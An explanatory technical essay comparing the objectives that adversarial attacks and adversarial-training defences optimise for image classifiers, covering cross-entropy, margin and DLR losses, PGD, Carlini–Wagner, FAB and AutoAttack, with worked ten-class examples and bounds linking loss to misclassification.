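# Should adversarial training use the attacker's objective? Loss-minimising attacks and loss-maximising defences

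## What attackers and defenders each optimise

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, so that small malicious changes to an input do not change its answer. The defender keeps attacking the model during training and trains it on the altered inputs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) brought the problem of such changes to wide notice in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference, and an accurate network labelled every picture in one set "ostrich". They called such inputs adversarial examples, a term that now covers any input that someone has changed, within an agreed limit, so that the model gets it wrong. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, still count adversarial training among the most effective defences.

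Attackers and defenders search for altered inputs somewhat differently. An attacker needs an input that the model gets wrong. A defender using the standard method looks for the input with the highest training loss, a smooth measure of how badly the model is doing, but the model may still get that input right. Zhang, Xu and colleagues called this an inconsistency in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) and wanted the two searches harmonised. Robey, Pappas and colleagues argued seemingly the opposite in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023), saying that attacker and defender must optimise different functions. Whether the two positions conflict depends on what each player maximises or minimises.

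### Logits, losses and margins

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values) and computes one raw score for each of K possible classes. These scores are the logits, written z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Researchers treat a classifier's outputs as probabilities, and the predicted class is the one with the largest probability (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*).

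The classification error, or 0-1 loss, is 1 if the predicted class differs from the true class y and 0 if it matches. The attacker and the defender both ultimately care about this error, since the usual score for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. But the error is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. A small change to a correctly classified image normally leaves it at 0, so gradient-based methods can't use it to find which direction leads towards a mistake.

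Researchers therefore optimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error. The usual choice is cross-entropy, ℓ = −ln p_y, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. The loss is 0 when this probability is 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5 and 4.61 when it is 0.01. Most of the dispute arises because cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability. If the model gives the true class 0.11, the loss is the same whether the remaining 0.89 goes to one other class or is spread thinly over nine.

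The negative margin keeps track of the strongest rival:

$$M = \max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y$$

M is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. The model is wrong when M is positive and right when it is negative. Since softmax exponentiates the logits, M also equals ln(p_rival / p_y), which is easy to work out by hand. M is differentiable almost everywhere, so a gradient method can increase it, and Robey and colleagues build their attack on this property.

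There also has to be a limit on what the attacker may change. The perturbation ball around x is the set of all allowed versions of x. Most of the literature discussed here uses the L-infinity ball, in which every pixel may move by at most ε:

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i\}$$

The attacker may change every pixel, as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step scale of pixel brightness. This limit is a convention that makes attacks comparable, and Carlini and Wagner note that no such distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

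### The defender's min-max problem

The standard formula for adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. In the notation above it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\; \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big) \right]$$

In this formula, f_θ is the classifier with adjustable parameters θ, and ℓ(f_θ(x′), y) is the cross-entropy on a changed input x′ whose true class is still y. The inner "max" holds the model fixed and searches the ball for the change that raises the loss most; this search is the inner attack. 𝔼 averages the resulting loss over labelled examples from the data distribution D, which the training set approximates. The outer "min" adjusts θ to lower that average. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva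 and colleagues, 2018) turn the formula into a loop. The defender draws a batch of inputs, finds the loss-maximising perturbation of each under the current parameters, takes a small step in θ that lowers the loss on those perturbed inputs, and repeats with the next batch.

Nobody solves the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which raises the loss in small steps and moves the input back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the min-max objective as an approximation to the risk under attack, whose quality depends on the strength of the training attack, the number of random restarts, the shape of the ball and the capacity of the model.

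The formula also replaces the classification error with the cross-entropy loss ℓ. Robey and colleagues begin from a version that uses the error itself, in which one player tries to raise the error rate and the other tries to lower it. This is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The game is still zero-sum with cross-entropy, but the inner search now looks for inputs with high loss, and an input with a very high loss need not be an adversarial example.

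### The complaint of 2020

Zhang and colleagues gave the mismatch as one of two reasons for their own defence, friendly adversarial training. They wrote that attackers try "to confidently fool the model" and are not maximising the loss, whereas defenders generate the highest-loss data "regardless of the model's predictions". They concluded that the two "should be harmonized".

The description of the defender is accurate, since nothing in the min-max formula checks whether x′ fools the model. The description of the attacker needs more care, because a search for confident errors does not lead to low losses. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) explains why an attacker would want confidence. An input that only just crosses the decision boundary is enough to fool the model, but a defender can undo such an attack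 by shifting the decision threshold a little, so the attacker does better to push the input as far into the wrong class as the limit on changes allows. Attackers have a second motive for seeking confident errors, because they often cannot inspect the model they mean to fool and have to build their inputs against a substitute. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) reports wide agreement that high-confidence errors are more likely to carry over from one model to another.

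*Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, formulates this confident attack as maximising the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score, within the limit on changes. This difference is the negative margin, M. Maximising M pushes p_y down relative to its strongest rival, and cross-entropy rises as p_y falls. Once the model is clearly wrong, the confident attacker and the loss-maximising defender therefore usually search in the same direction. Their directions can differ while the model is still right, or nearly so. The complaint is right that the two searches differ, but that difference is no reason to think that attackers want the loss to be low.

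### Three things an attacker might minimise

Some of the confusion comes from the word "minimise", which the literature attaches to at least three quantities.

**The size of the change.** The attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, with no preset limit on its size. Szegedy and colleagues posed their problem this way, as did Carlini and Wagner. More recently, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combines attacks of this type to trace how a model's robust accuracy falls as the permitted change grows. The smallest successful change ends practically on the decision boundary, where M is about zero, so the model scores the wrong class barely above the right one. *Wild Patterns* describes the belief that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed as the main misconception about them. It argues that small changes are good for studying how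 sensitive a network is, but that a security test should assume an attacker who makes the largest change allowed.

**The loss towards a chosen wrong class.** In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular wrong answer t, and lowers −ln p_t, the cross-entropy computed as if t were the right label. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, give the current textbook contrast: a targeted attack minimises the loss for the target label, and an untargeted one maximises the loss for the true label. The opposite verbs describe similar behaviour, because probability that moves to t has to come from somewhere, and much of it comes from the true class. Szegedy and colleagues put this loss and the size of the change into a single expression,

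$$\min_r \; c\,|r| + \ell\big(f(x+r),\, t\big)$$

where r is the change and c sets how heavily its size counts. Their abstract nevertheless describes the perturbations as found by "maximizing the network's prediction error". Both descriptions are fair, and a reader who had only one of them could come away with the wrong idea of how attacks work.

**The true-class loss among inputs that already fool the model.** This search belongs to friendly adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues keep the perturbation ball, discard every input in it that the model does not misclassify by a set amount ρ, and take the one with the lowest loss from what remains:

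$$\min_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \ell\big(f(x'), y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell\big(f(x'), y\big) - \min_{j}\, \ell\big(f(x'), j\big) \ge \rho$$

With cross-entropy, the constraint simplifies. Its left-hand side is −ln p_y + ln p_max, where p_max is the largest probability the model gives to any class. For a misclassified input, this equals the negative margin, M. Under this rule, the defender therefore looks for the lowest-loss input with M of at least ρ. Unlike in the minimum-change search, the size of the change doesn't matter as long as the input stays inside the ball. The defender wants just enough confidence, whereas the attacker in the confident attack of *Wild Patterns* wants as much as possible.

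### One example with ten classes

Suppose a classifier has ten classes and three points in an input's perturbation ball matter. At A, the model is nearly undecided, giving the true class a probability of 0.11 and each of the nine others about 0.099. At B, it splits most of the probability almost evenly between the true class and one other, and predicts the other. At C, it predicts a wrong class with high confidence. Points A and B follow an example by Robey and colleagues, with numbers added.

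| Point | True class | Strongest wrong class | Model's answer | Cross-entropy | Negative margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.099 | right | 2.21 | −0.11 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.55 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.97 | wrong | 3.91 | 3.88 |

A defender who maximises cross-entropy picks C, which also suits an attacker because C is a strong adversarial example. If the ball is smaller and excludes C, the highest remaining loss is 2.21, at A. The search then returns A, which the model classifies correctly, even though B is still in the ball and would have fooled the model. Maximising the negative margin selects C when the ball contains it and B when it doesn't. A targeted attack aimed at the wrong class that scores highest at B and C makes the same choices.

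The friendly rule's choice depends on ρ. With ρ = 0.1, both B and C pass the test and B has the lower loss, so the rule picks B. With ρ = 1, B fails because its margin is only 0.20, so the rule picks C.

| Search | A, B and C in reach | Only A and B in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cross-entropy | C | A |
| Highest negative margin | C | B |
| Friendly rule, ρ = 0.1 | B | B |
| Friendly rule, ρ = 1 | C | no candidate |

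The literature tends to conflate two disagreements, one over A and B and the other over B and C. The classification error is 0 at A and 1 at B, so a search that returns A has failed by the standard that both attacker and defender care about. The error is 1 at both B and C, so it can't be used to choose between them. Someone who wants to train on B rather than C has to argue from how the model learns, for instance that C is too hard an example to be useful early in training. Zhang and colleagues argue this way, and the merits of their case have little to do with what attackers want.

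### How far loss and error can come apart

The K class probabilities add up to 1, and this determines how much room there is for the failure at A. If an input is classified correctly, the true class has the largest probability, so that probability is at least 1/K and the loss is at most ln K. If an input is misclassified, some wrong class has at least as much probability as the true class. The two together cannot exceed 1, so the true class has probability at most 1/2 and the loss is at least ln 2, about 0.69.

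The same limits come out of a more general relation between loss and margin. Dividing through by the true class's term in the softmax formula gives ℓ = ln(1 + Σ e^(z_j − z_y)), with the sum running over the K − 1 wrong classes. The largest term in the sum is e^M, and no other term can exceed it. Hence

$$\ln(1 + e^{M}) \;\le\; \ell \;\le\; \ln\big(1 + (K-1)\,e^{M}\big)$$

At the decision boundary, where M = 0, the left side is ln 2 and the right side is ln K. Point A lies on the upper limit because all its rivals are equally strong, and point B lies on the lower limit because it has a single rival.

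With two classes the thresholds coincide. The loss then rises strictly with the margin, so the two searches have the same solutions and the complaint about A does not apply. With ten classes, the model is right if the loss is below 0.69 and wrong if it is above 2.30, but it can be either in between. The upper threshold rises to 4.61 with a hundred classes and to 6.91 with the thousand classes of ImageNet, a much larger photograph benchmark.

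This limits the criticism by Robey and colleagues, who point out that the maximum surrogate loss can be arbitrarily large while the classification error is zero. Their example shows this as the number of classes grows without bound, but for any fixed K, the loss at a correctly classified input is at most ln K. If the inner attack on a ten-class model reaches a loss above 2.30, it has found an adversarial example, whatever function it was maximising. An exact loss maximiser can miss an adversarial example only if the highest loss in the ball lies inside the band and a correctly classified point has that loss. How often trained networks meet that condition is an empirical question. A, where the probability is spread almost evenly over all the classes, is the extreme case, chosen to make the gap as wide as possible.

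Mądry and colleagues say that a small adversarial loss guarantees that no allowed attack will fool the network. The defender can use the lower threshold, ln 2 (about 0.69), to make this precise. If the highest loss in a ball is below 0.69, that ball contains no adversarial example. The threshold also limits the share of inputs that can be vulnerable. Every input that has an adversarial example in its ball adds at least 0.69 to the sum of worst-case losses, so a model with an average worst-case loss of 0.1 can be vulnerable on at most 0.1/0.69 of inputs, or about 14%. Both guarantees require the true maximum loss in each ball, but PGD only finds a value that the true maximum may exceed.

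The threshold also resolves two small problems in the theory. Robey and colleagues describe cross-entropy as an upper bound on the classification error, which is not quite true with natural logarithms, because at B the error is 1 and the loss is only 0.80. Dividing the loss by ln 2 makes the bound hold without changing which inputs or parameters are optimal. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir call a direct mapping between margin and loss "highly challenging" and instead use an unspecified constant, the smallest scaled loss that any misclassified input can have. They assume this constant is positive, which is always true for cross-entropy because the constant is at least ln 2 times their scaling factor.

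### What "harmonise" can mean

Wang and colleagues use "harmonizing" to mean reconciling robustness with accuracy on unaltered inputs, which is a different subject from the dispute over attack and defence. In that dispute, it could mean any of three changes.

It could mean weakening the defender's search so that the model trains on B where the standard method would use C. Friendly adversarial training does this when ρ is small. This makes the training examples easier, but in one respect it takes the defender further from real attackers, who have good reasons to prefer C.

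Using the attacker's objective could mean searching for misclassification, so that the defender finds B where maximising the loss would find A. The friendly rule does this through its constraint, but it also softens the attack, so its two changes can look like one. Maximising the negative margin targets misclassification without the softening. BETA, the method of Robey and colleagues, uses this as its inner attack, while its defender still minimises cross-entropy. On this reading, the 2020 and 2023 papers agree about the fault in the standard recipe. Robey and colleagues call the result a non-zero-sum game because the two players now optimise different functions, but both functions are surrogates for the same classification error, which the attacker still tries to increase and the defender to reduce.

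The third possibility is to give the players payoffs that are not exact opposites. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of adversarial-example research, the defender's objective is to minimise an error rate, which is separate from whatever loss trains the network, and the attacker's objective need not be the opposite. The defender may want as many correct answers as possible while the attacker benefits only from particular mistakes. Biggio and colleagues give the example of spam, where the filter has to recognise legitimate email and the spammer wants the message to appeal to its readers. A spammer who can evade the filter only by making the message unreadable gains nothing, even though the filter has made an error. Neither cross-entropy nor the negative margin can represent that preference, and a defender who wanted to train against it would first have to find out what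 the attacker wants. *Wild Patterns* warns that real attackers may not have the objectives that such games assume, and suggests checking those assumptions against real attacks.

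## What attack algorithms look for: Carlini–Wagner, PGD and AutoAttack

Friendly adversarial training rests partly on the claim that attackers try to fool a model confidently and do not maximise its loss. Published attack algorithms are a good test of this claim because each has an explicit objective. Real criminals may work differently, but researchers use these algorithms to measure robust accuracy, so a defence's reputation depends on them.

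### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest change that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer t. They replace the condition "the model answers t" with a penalty that a gradient method can lower:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term is the squared Euclidean size of the change δ, and c weights the penalty f, which falls as t's logit rises relative to the largest other logit. Once t's logit leads by κ, f stays at −κ, so the search can lower the objective further only by shrinking the change. It therefore settles on roughly the smallest change that gives t a lead of κ.

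*CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper on ensemble attacks, gives the untargeted version, where any wrong class counts as success. Its f is the true-class logit minus the highest other logit, again with a floor at −κ. This is the negative margin M with its sign reversed, so the attacker raises M to κ and then stops.

In a test on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded when the weight c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary, because the early steps moved towards an error without limiting the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works.

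Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for their main experiments, so that the attack stops as soon as it reaches the decision boundary. They raised it to study transfer between models. With two MNIST models, each trained on half of the data, the share of examples that transferred rose linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second model was trained with defensive distillation, full transfer required a κ of 40.

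### Confidence and loss

An attacker who turns κ up cannot also be looking for a low loss. The bounds that relate loss to margin show how much loss comes with each level of confidence. For a ten-class model they give:

| Margin M of the wrong answer | True-class probability, at most | Lowest possible cross-entropy | Highest possible cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 3.24 |
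| 5 | 0.0067 | 5.01 | 7.20 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 20.00 | 22.20 |

A misclassified input with a margin above ln 9, or about 2.2, has a higher loss than any correctly classified input. At a margin of 20, where nearly all of Carlini and Wagner's examples transferred, the loss is at least 20.

A search can be both "confident" and "loss-minimising" only if it fixes the required confidence in advance. Without that condition, minimising the true-class loss would just make the model more confident in the right answer. Friendly adversarial training sets the condition with the threshold ρ, and the Carlini–Wagner attack uses κ similarly. With cross-entropy, both are thresholds on the same quantity, M, and both searches tend to end close to the threshold.

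Among misclassified images, the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the distance from the original image, with no perturbation ball, while the friendly rule minimises the loss inside a ball. In a ten-class model, errors with the same margin can differ in loss by up to about 2.2, depending on how many strong rivals the true class has, so the friendly rule favours an error with a single clear rival.

An attacker raises κ to help the example transfer, whereas a defender who wants easy training examples keeps ρ low.

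### Attacks that look for the nearest error

The premise of 2020 fits minimum-distance attacks best. A clear case is the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed to solve

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{j\neq y} z_j(x+\delta) \ge z_y(x+\delta)$$

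where ‖δ‖_p is the size of the change under a chosen measure, such as the largest change to any pixel. This problem contains no surrogate loss at all. At each step, FAB approximates the boundary between the true class and each rival by a flat surface and picks the nearest surface. It projects both the current point and the original image onto that surface, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections, overshooting slightly to help it cross. If the model misclassifies the new point, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continues from there. In this way it follows the boundary while creeping closer to where it started.

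One run of a minimum-norm attack such as Carlini–Wagner gives the smallest successful change found for each image, and so the model's robust accuracy at every value of ε. An attack that works inside a fixed ball, such as PGD, needs a new run for each ε.

FAB stops almost exactly on the decision boundary, so its examples have a margin near 0 and, with ten classes, a loss between 0.69 and 2.30. These losses are low for misclassified inputs, and the examples resemble those that friendly adversarial training would choose with ρ near 0. But the low loss is a by-product of minimising the distance to the original image. FAB does not favour the lower-loss error when two are equally close, and the friendly rule might choose an error much further away.

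### PGD maximises the loss

Projected gradient descent starts from a random point in the perturbation ball and repeats one update. For the L-infinity ball, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give a rule that reads, in the notation used here,

$$x_{k+1} = \text{Proj}_{B}\Big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\, \ell(f(x_k), y)\big)\Big)$$

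The gradient ∇ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same step α. The projection then clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. The search continues to raise the loss even after the model has made a mistake.

PGD with cross-entropy as ℓ is the same computation that the standard defence uses as its inner attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, called it the most popular white-box attack, meaning an attack with full access to the model. The inconsistency that Zhang and colleagues criticised in the same year therefore did not exist for the most popular attack.

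Tramèr and colleagues describe attacks in general as maximising a loss that is large when the model is wrong, and cross-entropy is the typical starting point. They describe even the Carlini–Wagner attack this way, as maximising a loss minus a penalty on the size of the change to the input.

The two kinds of objective produce different adversarial examples. In 2019, Roth and colleagues proposed a detector that adds random noise to an input and flags the input if the gaps between its logits shift too much. Tramèr and colleagues explain that it caught the usual Carlini–Wagner and PGD attacks because Carlini–Wagner examples lie so close to the decision boundary that noise often changes the model's answer, and because the model is abnormally confident about PGD examples.

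To get past the detector, Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image of another class and searched for a change that would give the attacked image the same logits. The altered images always fooled the classifier. The detector flagged 17% of them when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. After a further adjustment for the noise, it flagged none. The original paper had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. The attacker had a reason not to maximise the loss, because the classifier had to be as confident about the altered images as about normal ones. But an attacker with that aim would also not minimise the loss or stop at the decision boundary.

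### Why evaluators turned to margins

Cross-entropy has a technical weakness as an attack objective, which comes from the scale of the logits. If someone multiplies all of a model's logits by 100, every prediction stays the same, and so does the set of adversarial examples. The gradient of the loss does not:

$$\nabla_x \ell = \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,\big(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Each wrong class contributes to the gradient in proportion to its probability, so the gradient almost vanishes when the model is nearly certain of the true class. For example, if a three-class model has logits of 10 for the true class and 8 and 4 for the wrong classes, the wrong classes' probabilities add up to about 0.12. Multiplying the logits by 100 reduces that total to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

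Defensive distillation produced this effect unintentionally. It divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, during training but not afterwards, which leaves the network with very large logits. At a temperature of 100, Carlini and Wagner measured an average total logit size of 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. The defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's own attack, which uses logits instead of probabilities, succeeded on every image. They also got one of the earlier attacks to work again by dividing the logits by the temperature, but this failed for a simpler attack and they could not explain why.

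Cross-entropy has problems besides large logits. Carlini and Wagner called it the worst of the seven objectives they compared. Its gradient was around 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and around 1/2 at the closest adversarial example, so no single weight c could balance it against the size of the change throughout the search. But their measurements don't quite support the ranking. With random target classes on MNIST, cross-entropy succeeded every time, though its changes were 21% to 27% larger than the logit margin's. A margin between probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 74% of images, depending on how they kept pixel values in range. The logit margin's advantage came from using logits as well as from using a margin.

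PGD is less sensitive to the size of the gradient, because the sign function discards the size of any nonzero component. Tramèr and colleagues came across an evaluation in which PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% with the margin loss. They found this suspicious because the two losses usually give results within a few percentage points of each other, and they discovered that the code had left out the sign function.

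The margin M does not vanish when the model is confident, but it still grows with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle disrupt it too. Croce and Hein removed the dependence with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, loss:

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j\neq y} z_j - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} = \frac{M}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the three-class example it equals −2/6, or −0.33, and multiplying the logits by 100 changes nothing. It is positive only if the model is wrong. The denominator uses the third logit because with the second the ratio would be −1 for every correctly classified input, which would leave no gradient.

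Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks, using the same improved version of PGD for each loss. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin and 48.53% with DLR, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. On individual models, the margin was up to 21 points weaker than DLR and at most 5 points stronger.

### AutoAttack combines several objectives

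Croce and Hein then built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds.

| Component | What it optimises |
|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Raises cross-entropy inside the ball, towards any wrong class |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | Raises a targeted DLR loss inside the ball, for nine wrong classes in turn |
| Targeted FAB | Minimises the size of the change needed to reach each of nine wrong classes |
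| Square Attack | Improves a loss computed from the model's output scores, by random search inside the ball, without gradients |

APGD is PGD with an automatic step size, which starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the objective, or if progress has stalled. After each halving, it restarts from the best point so far.

The final score depends only on classification error, so researchers judge surrogate losses by how many errors attacks find when using them. Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 models show how much that number can vary. The model from Mądry et al. used standard adversarial training, and the other three come from defences by Atzmon et al., Pang et al. and Xiao et al. All figures are percentages of test images that the model still classified correctly under attack, with ε at or very near 8/255.

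| Model | No attack | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

Pang's model appears to have a robust accuracy of 89.48% when attacked using cross-entropy, but the true figure is zero. The cross-entropy attack does almost as badly on Atzmon's model. Croce and Hein showed that the gradient there was zero for nearly every pixel, and that dividing the logits by a constant gave a far more accurate result.

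The choice of objective hardly matters on the standard adversarially trained model. The four attacks together fooled the model on 43.10% of the test images that it had originally classified correctly, and the attack that maximises cross-entropy did so on 42.39% by itself. Loss maximisation therefore found about 98% of the known vulnerable images. It missed some of the remaining 2% because the gradient search failed to reach the highest loss, so the share missed because cross-entropy was the wrong objective may be even smaller. These figures exclude vulnerable images that all four attacks missed, which no one can count.

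Some of the apparent advantage of DLR also comes from trying nine target classes. The untargeted DLR attack, even with five random restarts, left Mądry's model with 46.03% accuracy, so it was weaker than the cross-entropy attack. Croce and Hein found the targeted version stronger in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A fair test of the objective alone would use the same targets and number of steps for both losses.

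Xiao's defence shows that an attack can fail because of bad gradients rather than a bad objective. Its activation function makes the network's output jump after tiny changes to the input, which ruins the gradients. FAB found no adversarial examples, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients, did best of the four attacks. Tramèr and colleagues later attacked an adversarially trained version of this defence with ordinary cross-entropy, but got a usable gradient by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations at each step. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, from the 50.0% that the original paper had claimed.

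Researchers have continued to judge attacks by their success. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a method that builds an ensemble by repeatedly adding the attack and number of steps that most increase its success per extra step.

### When the objective and the goal come apart

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, most of which their designers had already tested with attacks tailored to them. One recurring fault in those tests was a loss that was not "consistent", meaning that raising it did not always make the attack stronger. An attack can fully maximise such a loss and still fail to fool the system.

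A defence by Yin and colleagues used a separate detector for each class. In one version, the system answered with the class whose detector gave the highest score, and rejected the input if that score was too low. The original test attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. But the same change to the image can raise the true class's score by as much, leaving the answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead used what was in effect a targeted margin. For each wrong class in turn, they raised the gap between its score and that of its strongest competitor. With the defence set to reject 5% of normal images, this attack lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

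By this definition, cross-entropy is inconsistent whenever there are more than two classes. In the earlier ten-class example, a search that moves from B to A raises the loss but replaces a misclassified input with a correctly classified one. The margin, which BETA also uses, passes the basic test because its sign alone shows whether the model is wrong.

An inconsistent loss can still work well enough. Tramèr and colleagues knowingly used one against a defence in which three networks vote. Their loss was the cross-entropy of the networks' averaged probabilities, which wastes effort on the third network because an attacker needs only two votes. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

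Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured the effect of a mismatch more directly. They built a detector with three scores: one for inconsistencies between the network's inner layers, one for instability in its output, and one that combined the two. They attacked each score in turn and tested the images against all three. The attacks raised cross-entropy while lowering the chosen detector score, and an image counted as a success only if it fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

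The strongest attack on each deployed score was the one aimed at it. When the system used the output score, robust accuracy was 46.5% under the matching attack, 47.3% under an attack aimed at the combined score, and 64.5% under an attack aimed at the inner-layer score. The difference between the first two is well within the variation between runs. The detector's threshold was strict enough to flag half of all harmless images, so the figures are better for comparing attacks than for judging how safe the system would be in use.

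Yun and colleagues also measured whether the two parts of the attacker's objective conflicted. For 99.8% of 1,000 images that already fooled the classifier, the direction that increased the classification loss opposed the direction that lowered the inner-layer score. On unaltered images, the two directions were nearly unrelated. An attacker who increased the loss further would therefore run a higher risk of being caught by this detector, much as PGD did with the detector by Roth and colleagues.

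### How far the premise holds

The claim that attackers do not maximise the loss is true of FAB and of the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0. It is also literally true of attacks that maximise the margin or DLR inside a ball, but these usually also raise the cross-entropy once the model is wrong. The claim is false for PGD with cross-entropy, and one of AutoAttack's four components is this kind of attack.

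These attacks give little support to the inference from "attackers do not maximise the loss" to "defenders should train on low-loss errors". None of them minimises the true-class loss among errors, and an attacker who wants the model to be confident in its wrong answer has to accept a high loss. A defender who wants to imitate attackers must also choose which ones, since AutoAttack alone combines searches for high loss, for a wrong answer that outscores the right one, and for the smallest input change that causes an error.

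## Madry's adversarial training: why the defender maximises loss

A defender can't know in advance which of several objectives an attacker will use. Mądry and colleagues therefore start from what a robust model should guarantee, that no allowed change to an input will fool it, rather than fixing the weaknesses that particular attacks expose. They train on the highest-loss input in the perturbation ball because a low enough loss there rules out errors everywhere else in the ball.

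### What a low worst-case loss guarantees

Every misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, about 0.69. If the highest loss in a ball is below that, the ball contains no errors, so an attacker will not find one there by looking for a high loss, a large margin or the nearest error.

A low loss at some other point gives much weaker protection. In the earlier ten-class example, suppose that training lowers the loss at B from 0.80 to 0.50 but leaves the loss at C at 3.91. The model now answers correctly at B, so the attacker uses C.

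By the same threshold, the share of vulnerable inputs is at most the average worst-case loss divided by ln 2. Mądry and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one with layers ten times as wide as the other. The wide network finished with an average loss of 0.0218 on attacked training images. If PGD had found the true maxima, at most 3.1% of those images could have been vulnerable. The narrow network finished at 1.11, which gives a limit of 160% and so rules nothing out. Yet under a 20-step PGD attack on test images, the two networks had similar accuracy, 45.8% for the wide one and 43.7% for the narrow one. The limit applies only to the images on which the defender measured the loss, and the wide network's low limit did not carry over to new images.

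Robey and colleagues write that replacing the classification error with a surrogate "voids all guarantees" on robustness. This is too strong, because the ln 2 limit holds for the surrogate. But the limit is informative only when the average worst-case loss is below 0.69. Above that level, a defender could lower the loss, for example from 1.5 to 1.1, without removing any errors.

The negative margin gives the same guarantee, since a ball contains no adversarial example if its highest negative margin is below zero. This test also identifies safe balls that the cross-entropy test misses, because a ball can be safe even when its highest cross-entropy is well above 0.69. The guarantee is therefore a good reason to train against the worst point in the ball, but it doesn't show that "worst" should mean the highest cross-entropy.

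### How close PGD comes to the maximum

The guarantee depends on the maximum loss, but PGD climbs from wherever it starts and can stop at a local peak. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

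The peaks were about as far apart as random points in the ball would be, and the loss dipped along the line between two peaks. The ball around an image therefore seems to contain many separate peaks of similar height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find a much higher one, although they acknowledged that an isolated higher peak might exist.

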